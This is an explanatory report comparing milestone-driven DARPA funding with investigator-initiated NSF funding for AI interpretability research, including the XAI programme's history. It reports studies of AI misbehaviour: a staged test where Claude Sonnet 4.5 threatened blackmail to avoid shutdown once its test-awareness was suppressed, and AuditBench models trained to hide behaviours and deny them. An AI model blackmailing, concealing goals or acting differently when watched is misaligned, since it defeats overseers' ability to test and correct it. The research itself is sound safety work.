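# Milestone-driven and investigator-initiated government funding for AI interpretability research

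## Interpretability research and the two ways governments pay for it

AI interpretability is research that makes the behaviour and internal workings of AI models understandable to people. The field exists because developers do not write the rules of a modern language model by hand. They train the model on a very large body of text, which adjusts billions of numbers (the model's parameters, or weights), and they mostly cannot describe the steps by which the finished model produces fluent answers. Some researchers study models from the outside, by varying the input and watching the output. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of the field that explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it.

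AI companies do a good deal of this research, but DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, argues in *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams, that they underfund needs such as certifying a system for life-or-death military use because they have little commercial reason to meet them. The White House gave a second reason for government funding in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025): engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so the model is hard to predict and therefore hard to use where lives are at stake.

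The plan's main remedy is a one-sentence recommendation for a technology development programme led by DARPA. Its partners would be the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research across the sciences, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. The programme is to cover interpretability, AI control (techniques that keep a system to its operators' intent) and robustness against deliberate attack. The sentence gives no budget, duration or method for choosing teams. It is also not binding, since the plan only recommends actions, as Breaking Defense noted in *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* the day the plan was released. The three agencies then set up the programme, called AI Forge.

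Officials use "interpretability" more loosely than many researchers do. The House Science Committee's hearing charter, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), describes it as understanding how AI systems work. DARPA includes the "decisions, and impacts" of AI systems in its definition, and also wants methods that trace a failure to its cause without access to the model's internals. A project can therefore receive interpretability funding without examining a model's internals.

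### What an interpretability researcher does

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the whole sentence from its training text. Both would produce the same answer, so a researcher has to examine the model's internal computations to tell which happened.

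A language model turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers that each update them. These numbers are the model's activity. The quickest way to examine the activity is with a probe, which extracts one piece of information from it at one layer. In the classic version, researchers train a small classifier to predict a property of the text, such as whether it concerns a US state, from the activity alone.

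A newer readout, the Jacobian lens, needs no classifier. Anthropic's researchers described it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer $\ell$ they compute how a small change in the activity $h_\ell$ at one position in the text would alter the activity in the final layer, at that position and all later ones, and they average the result over a thousand prompts:

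$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ the position where its effect shows up. The researchers then take the activity from a single prompt, multiply it by $J_\ell$, and apply the model's final step, which converts activity into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of the words that this activity, on average, makes the model more likely to produce now or later. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic tried this on a prompt that, like the one about Dallas, takes two steps to answer: "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout partway through the layers, although it was not in the prompt and the model answered only "8".

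A list of words at each layer does not show how one step leads to the next. To find out, researchers decompose the activity into parts and trace the connections between them. The model's own neurons are unsuitable parts because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second network to reproduce the working of Claude 3.5 Haiku's neurons with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. (The better-known sparse autoencoder also splits a model's activity into features.) They labelled each feature by reading the passages of text that activate it, then drew a graph of which features drove which others on the Dallas prompt. In that graph, the "Dallas" features feed the "Texas" features, which combine with the "capital" features to push the model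 towards "Austin". A shortcut operates alongside this route, so both of the original guesses were partly right.

The graph describes the second network, however, and is only a hypothesis about the first. To test it, the researchers intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" features, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento". In an equivalent test on the spider question, Anthropic's researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. If the pattern had been a by-product of a computation elsewhere, the answer would have stayed 8. The field puts so much weight on interventions because they can show that a model uses some information, whereas a readout alone shows only that the information is present.

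The same tools have a more practical use. In one staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model did not blackmail him. But the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before it had written anything, and when Anthropic's researchers switched off the patterns connected with being in a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anyone who certifies models would want to know that, even if the rest of the model's workings never become clear. Researchers disagree over whether the field should aim for a complete or nearly complete account of a model (ambitious interpretability) or for tools that help with a specific task (pragmatic interpretability).

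### What the work consumes

The largest cost in the Dallas study was probably skilled labour. Twenty-seven people signed the paper. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a single prompt, even one only tens of words long. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from among the successes. At those rates, a hundred short prompts would take up to several hundred hours and yield about 25 good explanations, each covering a small part of what the model did. This estimate is rough, because researchers may give up early on the failures and the figures date from March 2025. The Jacobian lens takes much less labour, since researchers compute one matrix per layer and can then reuse it on any prompt. But it gives them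 less information, because in its basic form it can only show concepts that the model's vocabulary holds as a single unit.

Interpretability research also needs computing power. A team has to run the model under study, store its activity and, for a decomposition, train a second large network. Large-scale computing is often available only through long contracts, which the Action Plan, in AGORA's text, describes as far beyond the budgets of most academics. NSF has offered researchers some computing power and data since 2024 through a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared national facility.

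Funding does not guarantee the third input, access to the inside of a model. The derivative in the formula above, the decomposition and the swap of "Texas" for "California" all require the weights, or at least a way to read and change activity while the model runs. An ordinary customer of a commercial model sends text and gets text back. Anthropic's staff could do this work on Claude because Anthropic owns the model. Outside researchers mostly depend on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Anthropic released software for drawing such graphs on popular open-weight models, announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and later did the same for the Jacobian lens.

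Governments can also pay directly for access to models. According to the House Science Committee, NSF is putting $75 million and the chip company NVIDIA $77 million into a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, to build fully open models for science. The project's purpose is broader than interpretability, but interpretability researchers will also be able to use its models. For comparison, one of NSF's five-year research institutes typically costs about $20 million.

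### Two funding models, four questions

Under milestone-driven funding, the sponsor sets the problem, the metrics and the phases, and teams keep their money only if their results justify it. At DARPA, the standard example, a programme manager designs the programme, selects the teams (called performers) and can redirect or end their work. The main tool is the go/no-go review, a scheduled decision to continue or stop a project based on criteria the manager set beforehand.

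Under investigator-initiated funding, researchers propose both the question and the method, and peer reviewers judge the proposal. In NSF's merit review, the reviewers assess a proposal's intellectual merit and its broader impacts, meaning its benefit to society. An institute award is a large grant of this kind, made to a group of universities with a shared research agenda.

| | DARPA programme | NSF grant | NSF institute award |
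|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem? | The programme manager | The researchers, sometimes within a theme that NSF announces | NSF sets a broad theme, and the universities write the agenda |
| Who selects the teams? | The programme manager, with advice from government reviewers | NSF staff, relying on peer reviewers | NSF staff, relying on peer reviewers |
| What does the sponsor check during the work? | Results against fixed metrics, phase by phase | Yearly progress reports, with no score to reach | Yearly reports and periodic reviews of the whole institute |
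| Who can stop it? | The programme manager, usually at a go/no-go review | NSF, though no scheduled test forces the decision | NSF, which can withhold the next instalment |

If both agencies wanted to improve on the Dallas study, a DARPA manager might give teams a year to explain half of all prompts instead of a quarter, and to do it in minutes instead of hours, and might then drop the teams that fell short. The manager would first have to replace "satisfying insight", which is the researchers' own judgement, with something an outsider can score. At NSF, researchers would choose what to propose. One group might propose to find out why the method fails on the other three quarters of prompts, another might propose to abandon features, and reviewers would rank the two proposals against each other and against work on different subjects. If the first group discovered in its second year that it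 had asked the wrong question, it could usually change course and explain why in its next report.

Milestone-driven and investigator-initiated funding can each be short or long, although people often describe the choice between them as one of duration. DARPA's milestone-driven Explainable AI programme ran for about four years, longer than a typical three-year NSF grant. NSF's EAGER grants, which support early and untested ideas on topics the researchers choose, last two years at most. Investigator-initiated funding doesn't always require outside peer review either, since NSF staff can approve EAGER grants on their own judgement. The size and legal form of an award also vary independently of the funding model. For example, an agency can write milestones into an other transaction agreement, a federal contract outside both the ordinary procurement rules and the grant rules, and make that agreement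 as long or as short as it likes.

Distinguishing how long an award lasts from whether it has milestones matters more in this field than in most, because the models under study keep changing. Anthropic published the Dallas study in March 2025, on a model that was then five months old. Fifteen months later it published the spider study, which used a different method and newer models. A three-year grant that began on the day of the first paper would still have had more than a year to run when the second appeared.

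## Choosing the goal: full understanding of models or tools that work now

A funder must define success before it can write a milestone or judge a proposal, and interpretability researchers disagree about what success would be. In the first week of December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work on problems where a partial understanding already helps. Four days later Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, argued for continuing until the field fully understands how networks work.

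### The pragmatic case

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) prioritize the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), and they want their research to pay off within about ten years. They think AGI is likely enough within two to five years that work useful in that window deserves extra weight. Even if AGI were 20 years away, they would keep short feedback loops, because they think long-term progress mostly consists of shorter steps that researchers can check.

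They also doubt that a complete account of a modern model is within reach. They think some legible structure drives the main features of a network's behaviour, but that performance also depends on a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and research has made progress only on the legible part. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. When a researcher disables one component, others often compensate, so an intervention like the "Texas" swap can give unclear results. Newer models also reason at length and use outside tools, so a single behaviour can involve far more computation than a one-word answer about Austin. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, summed up Nanda's view of the most ambitious version of the field as "probably dead".

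They also worry that researchers can easily fool themselves. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and scored them mainly by how closely they reproduced a model's activity. The scores improved, but the team could not say how much a smaller error mattered. It now recommends using a "proxy task", which is a task researchers can attempt on today's models where success would be real evidence of progress on a problem that matters later.

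Their main example, like the staged blackmail test, concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise when it is being tested, which apparently explains why the model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the difference in the model's activity between one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. The tool worked even though the team understood little else about what was happening inside the model. Nanda and colleagues raise the possibility, which they think unlikely, that the subtracted pattern also carried some concept related to misbehaviour, in which case the intervention caused part of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal.

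Under the post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, one reader objected that nobody can predict what a fundamental discovery will lead to. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what mechanics or evolution would change, and would have done worse work had they considered only plans likely to prove useful within ten years. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true, and they want some researchers to follow their curiosity. But they expect that too many already do, because they enjoy it, so they advise setting a time limit on open exploration (they aim for two weeks) and extending it at most once. They also report, however, that Lindsey, whose team explores freely and produced their main example, finds tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way.

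A blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), instead criticizes how the pragmatic approach judges research. Tools that look inside a model take more resources than tools that only send it prompts, yet the pragmatic rule compares them on the same task. Over time, the post argues, the only research that survives is whatever beat prompting, whether or not it taught anyone how the model works. Nanda and colleagues had already argued that a task can itself test understanding. For example, researchers can plant a secret goal in a model and ask colleagues who don't know it to find it, or they can predict what a change to a prompt will do and then try it. This answers the objection where somebody has already thought of the task, but it answers it less fully for an insight that no current task calls for.

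### The ambitious case

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) begins with cases in which two explanations of a model predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that shares its developers' aims and one that only pretends to may give the same answer to every test question. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, and understanding its mechanism to using a proper debugger, which shows at once how many assumptions were wrong. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models. Without knowing why a safety method works, developers can't tell when it will stop working.

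A supporter in the comments added that pragmatic tools may work only up to a point, because using a tool's readings to correct a model rewards the model for evading the tool. A deeper understanding may be harder to evade. The same reader considered a research programme promising if it could produce results after ten years of work, much of it perhaps done by AI systems. Nanda's team also allows ten years, but this reader would accept results arriving near the end.

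Gao argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature switches on, replace the feature's real activity with what the explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs. They can also identify the components that produce a behaviour (a "circuit"), switch off everything else and check whether the behaviour survives. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and tighten them over time. As evidence of progress, he cites a well-known circuit from 2022 that contained more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in all. His team's recent circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison somewhat favours the new work, because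 his team trained new models designed to be easy to interpret. The next goal he names is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

The most serious reply, from another commenter, is that "full understanding" has no workable definition. No person can hold all the detail a large model has absorbed. A weaker definition would require only that a person could answer any given question after enough study. But to be certain of one answer, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires knowing all the detail. If they settle for an answer that is only more robust than before, it becomes unclear how the ambitious goal differs from the pragmatic one.

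Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible and defends the goal as a large bet with a large payoff. Christopher Potts of Stanford offers a more principled defence in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up. But the analogy also supports the pragmatists, since biology has produced many treatments without a complete account of a single cell.

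The two camps disagree more about how to judge ambitious work than about whether it should exist. Nanda and colleagues call it one bet among several, and the commenter who finds the goal unattainable still wants most of the ambitious agendas in the portfolio. But Nanda's team would judge ambitious work by its results on tasks, as it judges everything else, while Gao wants the field to reward rigour of explanation for its own sake. A funder who accepts both kinds of proposal into one competition has to choose between these standards, even if it leaves them out of the call for proposals.

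### Reliable diagnosis as a middle goal

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a target between the two. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a leading model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. This requires less than a complete account of the model but far more than a tool that finds a single fault. He bet strongly that interpretability would get there within five to ten years. But he also thought AI systems of enormous capability could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so he described the field as being in a race, and Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

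His own figures show how far there was to go. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, and he believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which puts the known share at around 3%. He argues that the race is not all-or-nothing, since each advance lets developers find more of a model's faults. That is reasonable, but a funder would have difficulty telling whether a project could detect "most model problems", because nobody knows how many problems a real model has.

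### Three questions that turn a goal into a funding requirement

A funder can compare goals as different as these by asking the same things of each:

1. Can the funder write success down in advance, so that someone outside the team could check it?
2. Can anyone measure partial progress within a year? Sponsors tend to review awards about that often.
3. Does a failed attempt leave something useful? Many attempts at hard goals fail, so much of what the money buys will come from them.

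The answers are easier to see on two specific goals, one ambitious and one pragmatic.

### Reverse-engineering a whole small model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, published a set of tiny networks in January 2026 as a challenge to the ambitious camp. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and do simple jobs such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers define an explanation of a network as an estimate of its accuracy that follows from the weights, without trying the network on examples. They then grade the estimate in two ways. The easier standard asks whether it comes closer to the true accuracy than random sampling does for the same amount of computing, where sampling means running the network on random inputs and counting its mistakes. The harder standard, which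 ARC treats as full understanding, counts surprise in bits:

$$S_{\text{total}} = S(\text{explanation}) + S(\text{accuracy} \mid \text{explanation})$$

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, and the second counts what it leaves unexplained. ARC regards a network as fully understood when their sum is no larger than the number of bits of selection applied by training.

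ARC works through this for a network with ten parameters that receives two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and must identify the smaller. Its decision depends on the sign of $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and take different values in six regions of the input space. In four regions, knowing whether $a_0$ or $a_1$ is larger is enough to prove that the network answers correctly. In the other two, $a_0$ and $a_1$ have to be almost equal, and they match to about one part in $2^{11}$. The network therefore errs only when $x_0$ and $x_1$ are nearly equal, on about one input in $2\pi \times 2^{11} \approx 13{,}000$, which is very close to its measured error rate. Checking the signs and sizes of the parameters takes 14 bits, comparing $a_0$ with $a_1$ in four regions takes 4, and the two near-equalities take 11 each. The total is 40 bits with almost nothing left over, and ARC thinks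 training plausibly had to supply about that many.

ARC believes it more or less understands the 32-parameter network, but it does not understand the one with 432 parameters. Its researchers worked out what 5 of the larger network's 16 neurons do. Most of the others are too densely connected for the same approach, and the researchers could not use what they knew to produce a competitive estimate of accuracy.

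This goal does well on the first question because ARC's challenge can be stated briefly. The task is to match random sampling at estimating the accuracy of the 432-parameter network, using the same computing effort. Results are averaged over copies of the network with noise added to the weights, so that a lucky guess doesn't count.

A score can miss partial progress. While studying the 432-parameter network, ARC's researchers learned enough about its method to build by hand a slightly larger network that does the same job with 99% accuracy, against 95.3% for the original, but this insight scores nothing on the challenge. A sponsor who looked only at the score would think the year had been wasted. ARC made progress measurable by choosing an easier problem, untrained networks with random weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), its researchers report beating sampling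 on wide networks of this kind, and they credit the result to reorganising their work around that target. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the simplest common type of neural network.) ARC has since opened the problem to outsiders through a contest with a prize pool of at least $100,000. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, notes that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper, and calls achieving the same result for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". ARC's progress can therefore be scored each year, but on a problem whose connection to real models is still a conjecture.

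A failed attempt would leave behind the public test networks, improved designs like the hand-built one, and perhaps better ways to estimate the chance of rare events, which random sampling handles badly because it almost never encounters them. Nanda and colleagues would discount all this, because they hold work on toy models to a higher standard, on the grounds that such models may have quirks that do not carry over to large ones. Gao, by contrast, expects small models to reveal patterns that recur in larger ones. Nobody has settled this, and going from 432 parameters to billions is a large step. ARC thinks the field probably has to make networks with a few hundred parameters easy to understand first.

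### Finding a hidden objective in a deployed model

Suppose instead that a funder wants a tool that detects whether a model on the market is pursuing an aim its developers did not intend. Nobody can check the tool's results directly, because nobody knows which models have such aims. If the tool finds nothing, the model may be clean or the tool may have missed something. Researchers get round this by planting behaviours in models themselves. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to one country, and then trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent questioned each model using one of several tools, then made ten guesses about what the model was hiding. It succeeded if any of the ten was right.

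The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, a second AI system writes many varied openings, and the model under test continues them as plain text. The tool does not examine the model's internal activity. Tools that read or altered that activity did worse than the best tool, though some beat plain chat on some models.

A funder can therefore specify a success rate, but the number means little unless the funder also says how the models learned the behaviours. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from demonstrations, its advantage over plain chat was modest, and mostly disappeared when the models had been trained harder not to confess. An objective that arose by accident in ordinary training would come about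 in neither way, so it is unclear which of these results, if either, predicts performance on a deployed model.

This goal's strength is that teams can show progress within a year, since scoring a new version of a tool takes far less time than that. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that easily obtained intermediate scores can mislead. Some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but didn't help the agent, which ignored the evidence or could not tell it from noise. A yearly review that measures the quality of the evidence could therefore pass a tool that doesn't help the agent catch anything more.

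Even a losing tool adds to the record of what works, because the 56 models and the scoring system are public. Depending on the tool, though, the tool itself may be worth little. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that puts a model's activity into sentences. Anthropic tried it on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted motive that led the model, among other things, to put chocolate in every recipe. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the activity produced a given sentence, and that the sentence may be invented. If such a tool failed at its task, it would not have explained the model either.

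### What funders' calls ask for

The US government's stated aims in the AI Action Plan and DARPA's guide to AI Forge are closer to the pragmatic end, since in both it seeks interpretability in order to use AI safely. An ambitious project can still win an ordinary NSF grant if it persuades the reviewers. ARC, a non-profit, runs a contest that is unusual in attaching prize money and a score to an ambitious goal.

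One of DARPA's own examples, certifying a system for life-or-death use, doesn't fit this pattern because it requires confidence that a fault is absent. A tool that finds 58% of planted behaviours supports at best an estimate of how many similar faults it would miss. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, a forum post, suggests that ambitious interpretability could conceivably produce guarantees, for example that an AI system honestly reports its beliefs, but finds no pragmatic equivalent. Ambitious interpretability has not produced such a guarantee either, for any model that people use.

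A funder who wants certification may do better with a narrower goal, such as fully explaining one safety-relevant behaviour without explaining the rest of the model. Gao thinks something like this is plausible, and suggests training a small, easily interpreted model to match an existing one on a restricted set of inputs. A funder could define success in advance as passing his faithfulness tests on those inputs, and measure progress each year by how many of them the explanation covers. A team that fell short would still produce a partial account of a real model, but the account would not cover inputs outside the set, where a hidden behaviour could still appear.

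## Running a programme by milestones: DARPA's Explainable AI

DARPA ran a programme called Explainable AI (XAI) to make AI systems understandable. It formulated the programme in 2015, called for proposals in August 2016 and funded research from May 2017 until 2021. DARPA wanted people who depend on an AI system's output, such as intelligence analysts and drone operators, to know when to believe it. It planned to judge explanations largely by whether they helped these people, and it did not require any team to explain how a whole network worked.

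David Gunning created XAI and ran it until 2019, when Matt Turek, who had joined the agency in 2018, took over. Gunning was on loan from a national laboratory and had managed DARPA programmes on two earlier tours. Between them, the two managers decided which problem mattered, what kind of team could work on it, who would test the results and when.

### The case for the programme

To start a DARPA programme, its manager has to persuade the agency that it is worth funding. The agency assesses every programme its staff propose using the eight questions in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, which was drawn up by George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977. XAI's call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), has enough detail to reconstruct the programme's answers to all of them except the cost. Gunning (2016) gave the cost in slides for prospective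 teams, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

| Heilmeier's question (shortened) | XAI's answer in 2016 |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? | Build AI systems that people can understand, trust to the right degree and manage |
| How is it done today, and with what limits? | Older systems based on logic could list their reasoning steps but coped badly with the real world; newer systems that learn from data work better but are opaque |
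| What is new, and why should it work? | Joint work by machine-learning researchers, interface designers and psychologists, building on early results |
| Who cares? | Intelligence analysts who receive AI recommendations, and the people who test and operate autonomous systems |
| What are the risks? | The most accurate methods are often the hardest to explain, and nobody has a settled way to measure an explanation |
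| How much will it cost? | About 8 to 12 development teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each, plus one psychology team |
| How long will it take? | Four years |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | Demonstrations in the first year, then three evaluations |

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, recall that DARPA spent a year surveying researchers and analysing possible strategies to prepare for the programme. By then a few groups had made progress in different directions, and Gunning turned these into three strategies. "Deep explanation" meant changing how a neural network learns so that its internal features are easier to explain. "Interpretable models" meant using other kinds of model whose structure people can follow. "Model induction" meant experimenting on any finished model from the outside and fitting a simpler, explainable model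 to its behaviour.

Gunning illustrated the problem mainly with a chart that placed machine-learning methods by accuracy and explainability, with deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees as the reverse. He labelled the explainability axis "notional". Nobody had measured it, so the premise that justified the programme was an informed guess, and DARPA would find out during the programme whether it was true.

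The catechism requires a manager to name the exams before the spending starts, but none of its eight questions asks what the manager will do if the technology changes before the final exam. The closest is "What are the risks?" Agencies can amend the list, as ARPA-H (2024), the US health agency modelled on DARPA, did by adding a question about making the results affordable and accessible to everyone.

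### The call and the choice of teams

DARPA posted the call on 10 August 2016, and Gunning presented it to interested researchers the next day. They could send a seven-page abstract by 1 September, and DARPA would say whether it was interested. Full proposals of up to 31 pages were due on 1 November, and anyone could submit one even after a discouraging reply. The abstract stage saved researchers work on proposals that had little chance. It also gave the manager an early view of the field, which an NSF programme officer who receives only finished proposals does not get.

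The call opened two technical areas to proposals. Teams in the first would build "explainable learners", working systems that each combined an explainable model with an interface for explaining it. One team in the second would summarise what psychologists know about explanation and build a computational model from it to predict which explanations would work. The government would supply the evaluator, and DARPA did not invite proposals for that role. Later descriptions of the programme, including the website of its software toolkit, XAITK, count evaluation as a third technical area, but it matters to anyone copying the design that the teams never competed for the job of testing themselves or each other.

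Every explainable-learner team had to address at least one of two "challenge problem" areas. In data analytics, a system sorts through video, images and text and recommends items to an analyst, who decides which to pursue. In autonomy, a system learns to carry out simulated missions, and an operator reviews what it did and decides what to delegate to it next. DARPA picked these areas because they combined two important branches of machine learning, classification and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), with two jobs the military needed done.

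Within those limits, the researchers proposed their own methods, test problems for the first phase and ways of measuring explanations. DARPA asked for measurable intermediate milestones, with numbers if possible. It excluded work that would mainly bring small improvements to existing practice, as well as neighbouring topics pursued for their own sake, such as how a computer should model its user.

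DARPA selected eleven explainable-learner teams, near the top of the range Gunning had expected. Three worked on both challenge areas, three only on autonomy and five only on data analytics. Most combined several institutions. The team led by the University of California, Berkeley, for instance, included Boston University, the University of Amsterdam and the software company Kitware. A group led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition took on the psychology work, and the Naval Research Laboratory became the evaluator.

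The selection rules in DARPA's call let a manager assemble such a spread. DARPA planned from the outset to fund a variety of techniques. It could weigh its "overall funding strategy" alongside the quality of a proposal, and it could accept only part of one. A panel that ranks proposals one by one may end up with five good versions of the same idea, whereas Gunning could pass over a fourth neural-network team to fund one that worked with probabilistic logic.

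At the rates in Gunning's slides, eleven teams would have cost about $35 million to $88 million over four years. These are planning figures, since DARPA did not set award sizes until it had seen the proposals. A team funded at the highest rate would have received about half as much per year as a typical NSF institute.

DARPA ruled out grants for this programme and instead used contracts, cooperative agreements (which resemble grants but give the agency a part in the work) or other transaction agreements. It kept the right to fund a team in instalments, with options for continued work at the end of a phase. Those options would have let a manager stop a team without cancelling an award midway.

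### Eighteen months, then thirty

The plan had two phases. In the first, lasting 18 months, teams would demonstrate their systems on problems of their own choosing, while the evaluator worked with them to define common test problems and measures. In the second, lasting 30 months, all the teams in a challenge area would face the common problems. The call set out what each side owed and when:

| Month | Explainable-learner teams | Psychology team |
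|---|---|---|
| 6 | Demonstrate on their own problems | Draft summary of theories of explanation |
| 12 | Demonstrate again | Final summary |
| 14–16 | Evaluation 1, on their own problems | |
| 24 | | Deliver the computational model |
| Each year of phase 2 | Evaluations 2 and 3, on common problems | Use the model to predict how well the teams' explanations will work |
| 48 | Deliver software toolkits | Deliver the model's software |

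DARPA also scheduled six programme-wide reviews, three of them in the first year, and visited each team at least once a year. Every team sent a technical report and a spending report each month. With monthly reports instead of NSF's yearly ones, a manager can notice in the spring that a team is stuck and suggest a change of direction before the autumn evaluation, but the reporting takes up researchers' time.

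Every milestone in the table is something to demonstrate or deliver, and none is a score that a team had to reach to keep its funding. On paper, a team that showed a poor system in month 12 would have met its milestone. DARPA set XAI's problem and schedule and supervised the work closely, but the programme's published plan lacked the fixed pass mark that people usually associate with the agency.

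DARPA could not set thresholds for explanations in 2016 because the measures did not exist yet, and it described measuring explanations as a research challenge in its own right. Gunning gave the programme 18 months to develop the measures and planned to apply them afterwards. The drawback was that by the time common tests were due, eleven teams had already spent those 18 months building systems around different problems.

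### Testing explanations on people

An accuracy score can be computed automatically, but DARPA could judge an explanation only by what a person did with it. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, written in 2019 when David Aha led the evaluation, describe the framework that the Naval Research Laboratory and the psychology team prepared for the first phase. Each team chose a task, trained its system and ran experiments in which users did the task under four conditions:

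- The team's system gives its answers without explanations.
- The same system explains every answer.
- The system gives partial explanations, with some elements removed.
- Users work with a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

Suppose an analyst has to find clips of trucks being loaded in a large video collection. Comparing her results in the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations, since the underlying model is the same. The partial condition helps to show which part of an explanation is useful to her, perhaps the highlighted region of the image or the sentence beneath it. The last condition helps to show whether she would have done better with the opaque system, as she might if a team had made its model easier to explain by making it less accurate.

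The evaluators wanted each experiment to measure how users rated the explanations, how well they could predict what the system would do in a new situation (their "mental model"), how well they did the task, and whether they relied on the system when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. The results can conflict. People may like a fluent explanation that gives them a false idea of the system, so a sponsor who collected only ratings could end up rewarding good presentation.

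A Rutgers University study directly measured radiologists' mental model of an algorithm that makes decisions about collapsed lungs. The team explained the algorithm's decisions by showing the radiologists well-chosen examples from what it had learned. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. That is a success by XAI's standard, because a doctor who can anticipate a tool's answers has some basis for deciding when to rely on it. It would be a modest result for a researcher who wanted to know how the algorithm computes its answers.

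DARPA expected human studies to be costly and planned three levels of testing. Teams could run automatic checks at any time, collect quick judgements on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (a website where people do small paid tasks) perhaps monthly, and hold intensive sessions with users once a year. About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Some 10,800 of them, or 85%, worked through an experiment on their own, and researchers guided the other 1,900. Each study needed approval from a local ethics board and then from a Defense Department office, so a sponsor has to allow time for both when it schedules a human evaluation.

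Turek summarised what the programme learned from these studies:

- Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave them.
- Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter.
- Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were especially valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of reading an explanation could make people perform worse.
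- Results on the measures could change over time.
- Letting users give the system advice raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone.

He gives no effect sizes for these lessons, and they come from studies with different tasks and users, so they are more useful for designing a test than for estimating how much explanations help. The second lesson matters to a programme manager because if the evaluator picks an easy task, users will do well without help and a good explanation method will appear worthless. The same method might pass on a harder task. Whether a team met a threshold written before anyone had tried the task on users would therefore have depended as much on the evaluator's choice of task as on the team's work.

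### What the managers changed

DARPA kept to much of its plan. It held three major evaluations, one in the first phase and two in the second, although the first was in autumn 2018, slightly later than planned. The programme ended on schedule and left a public toolkit of software, papers and lessons. The same eleven teams appear in the 2017 and 2019 lists, and Gunning and colleagues still refer to eleven teams in 2021 and do not mention DARPA stopping any of them.

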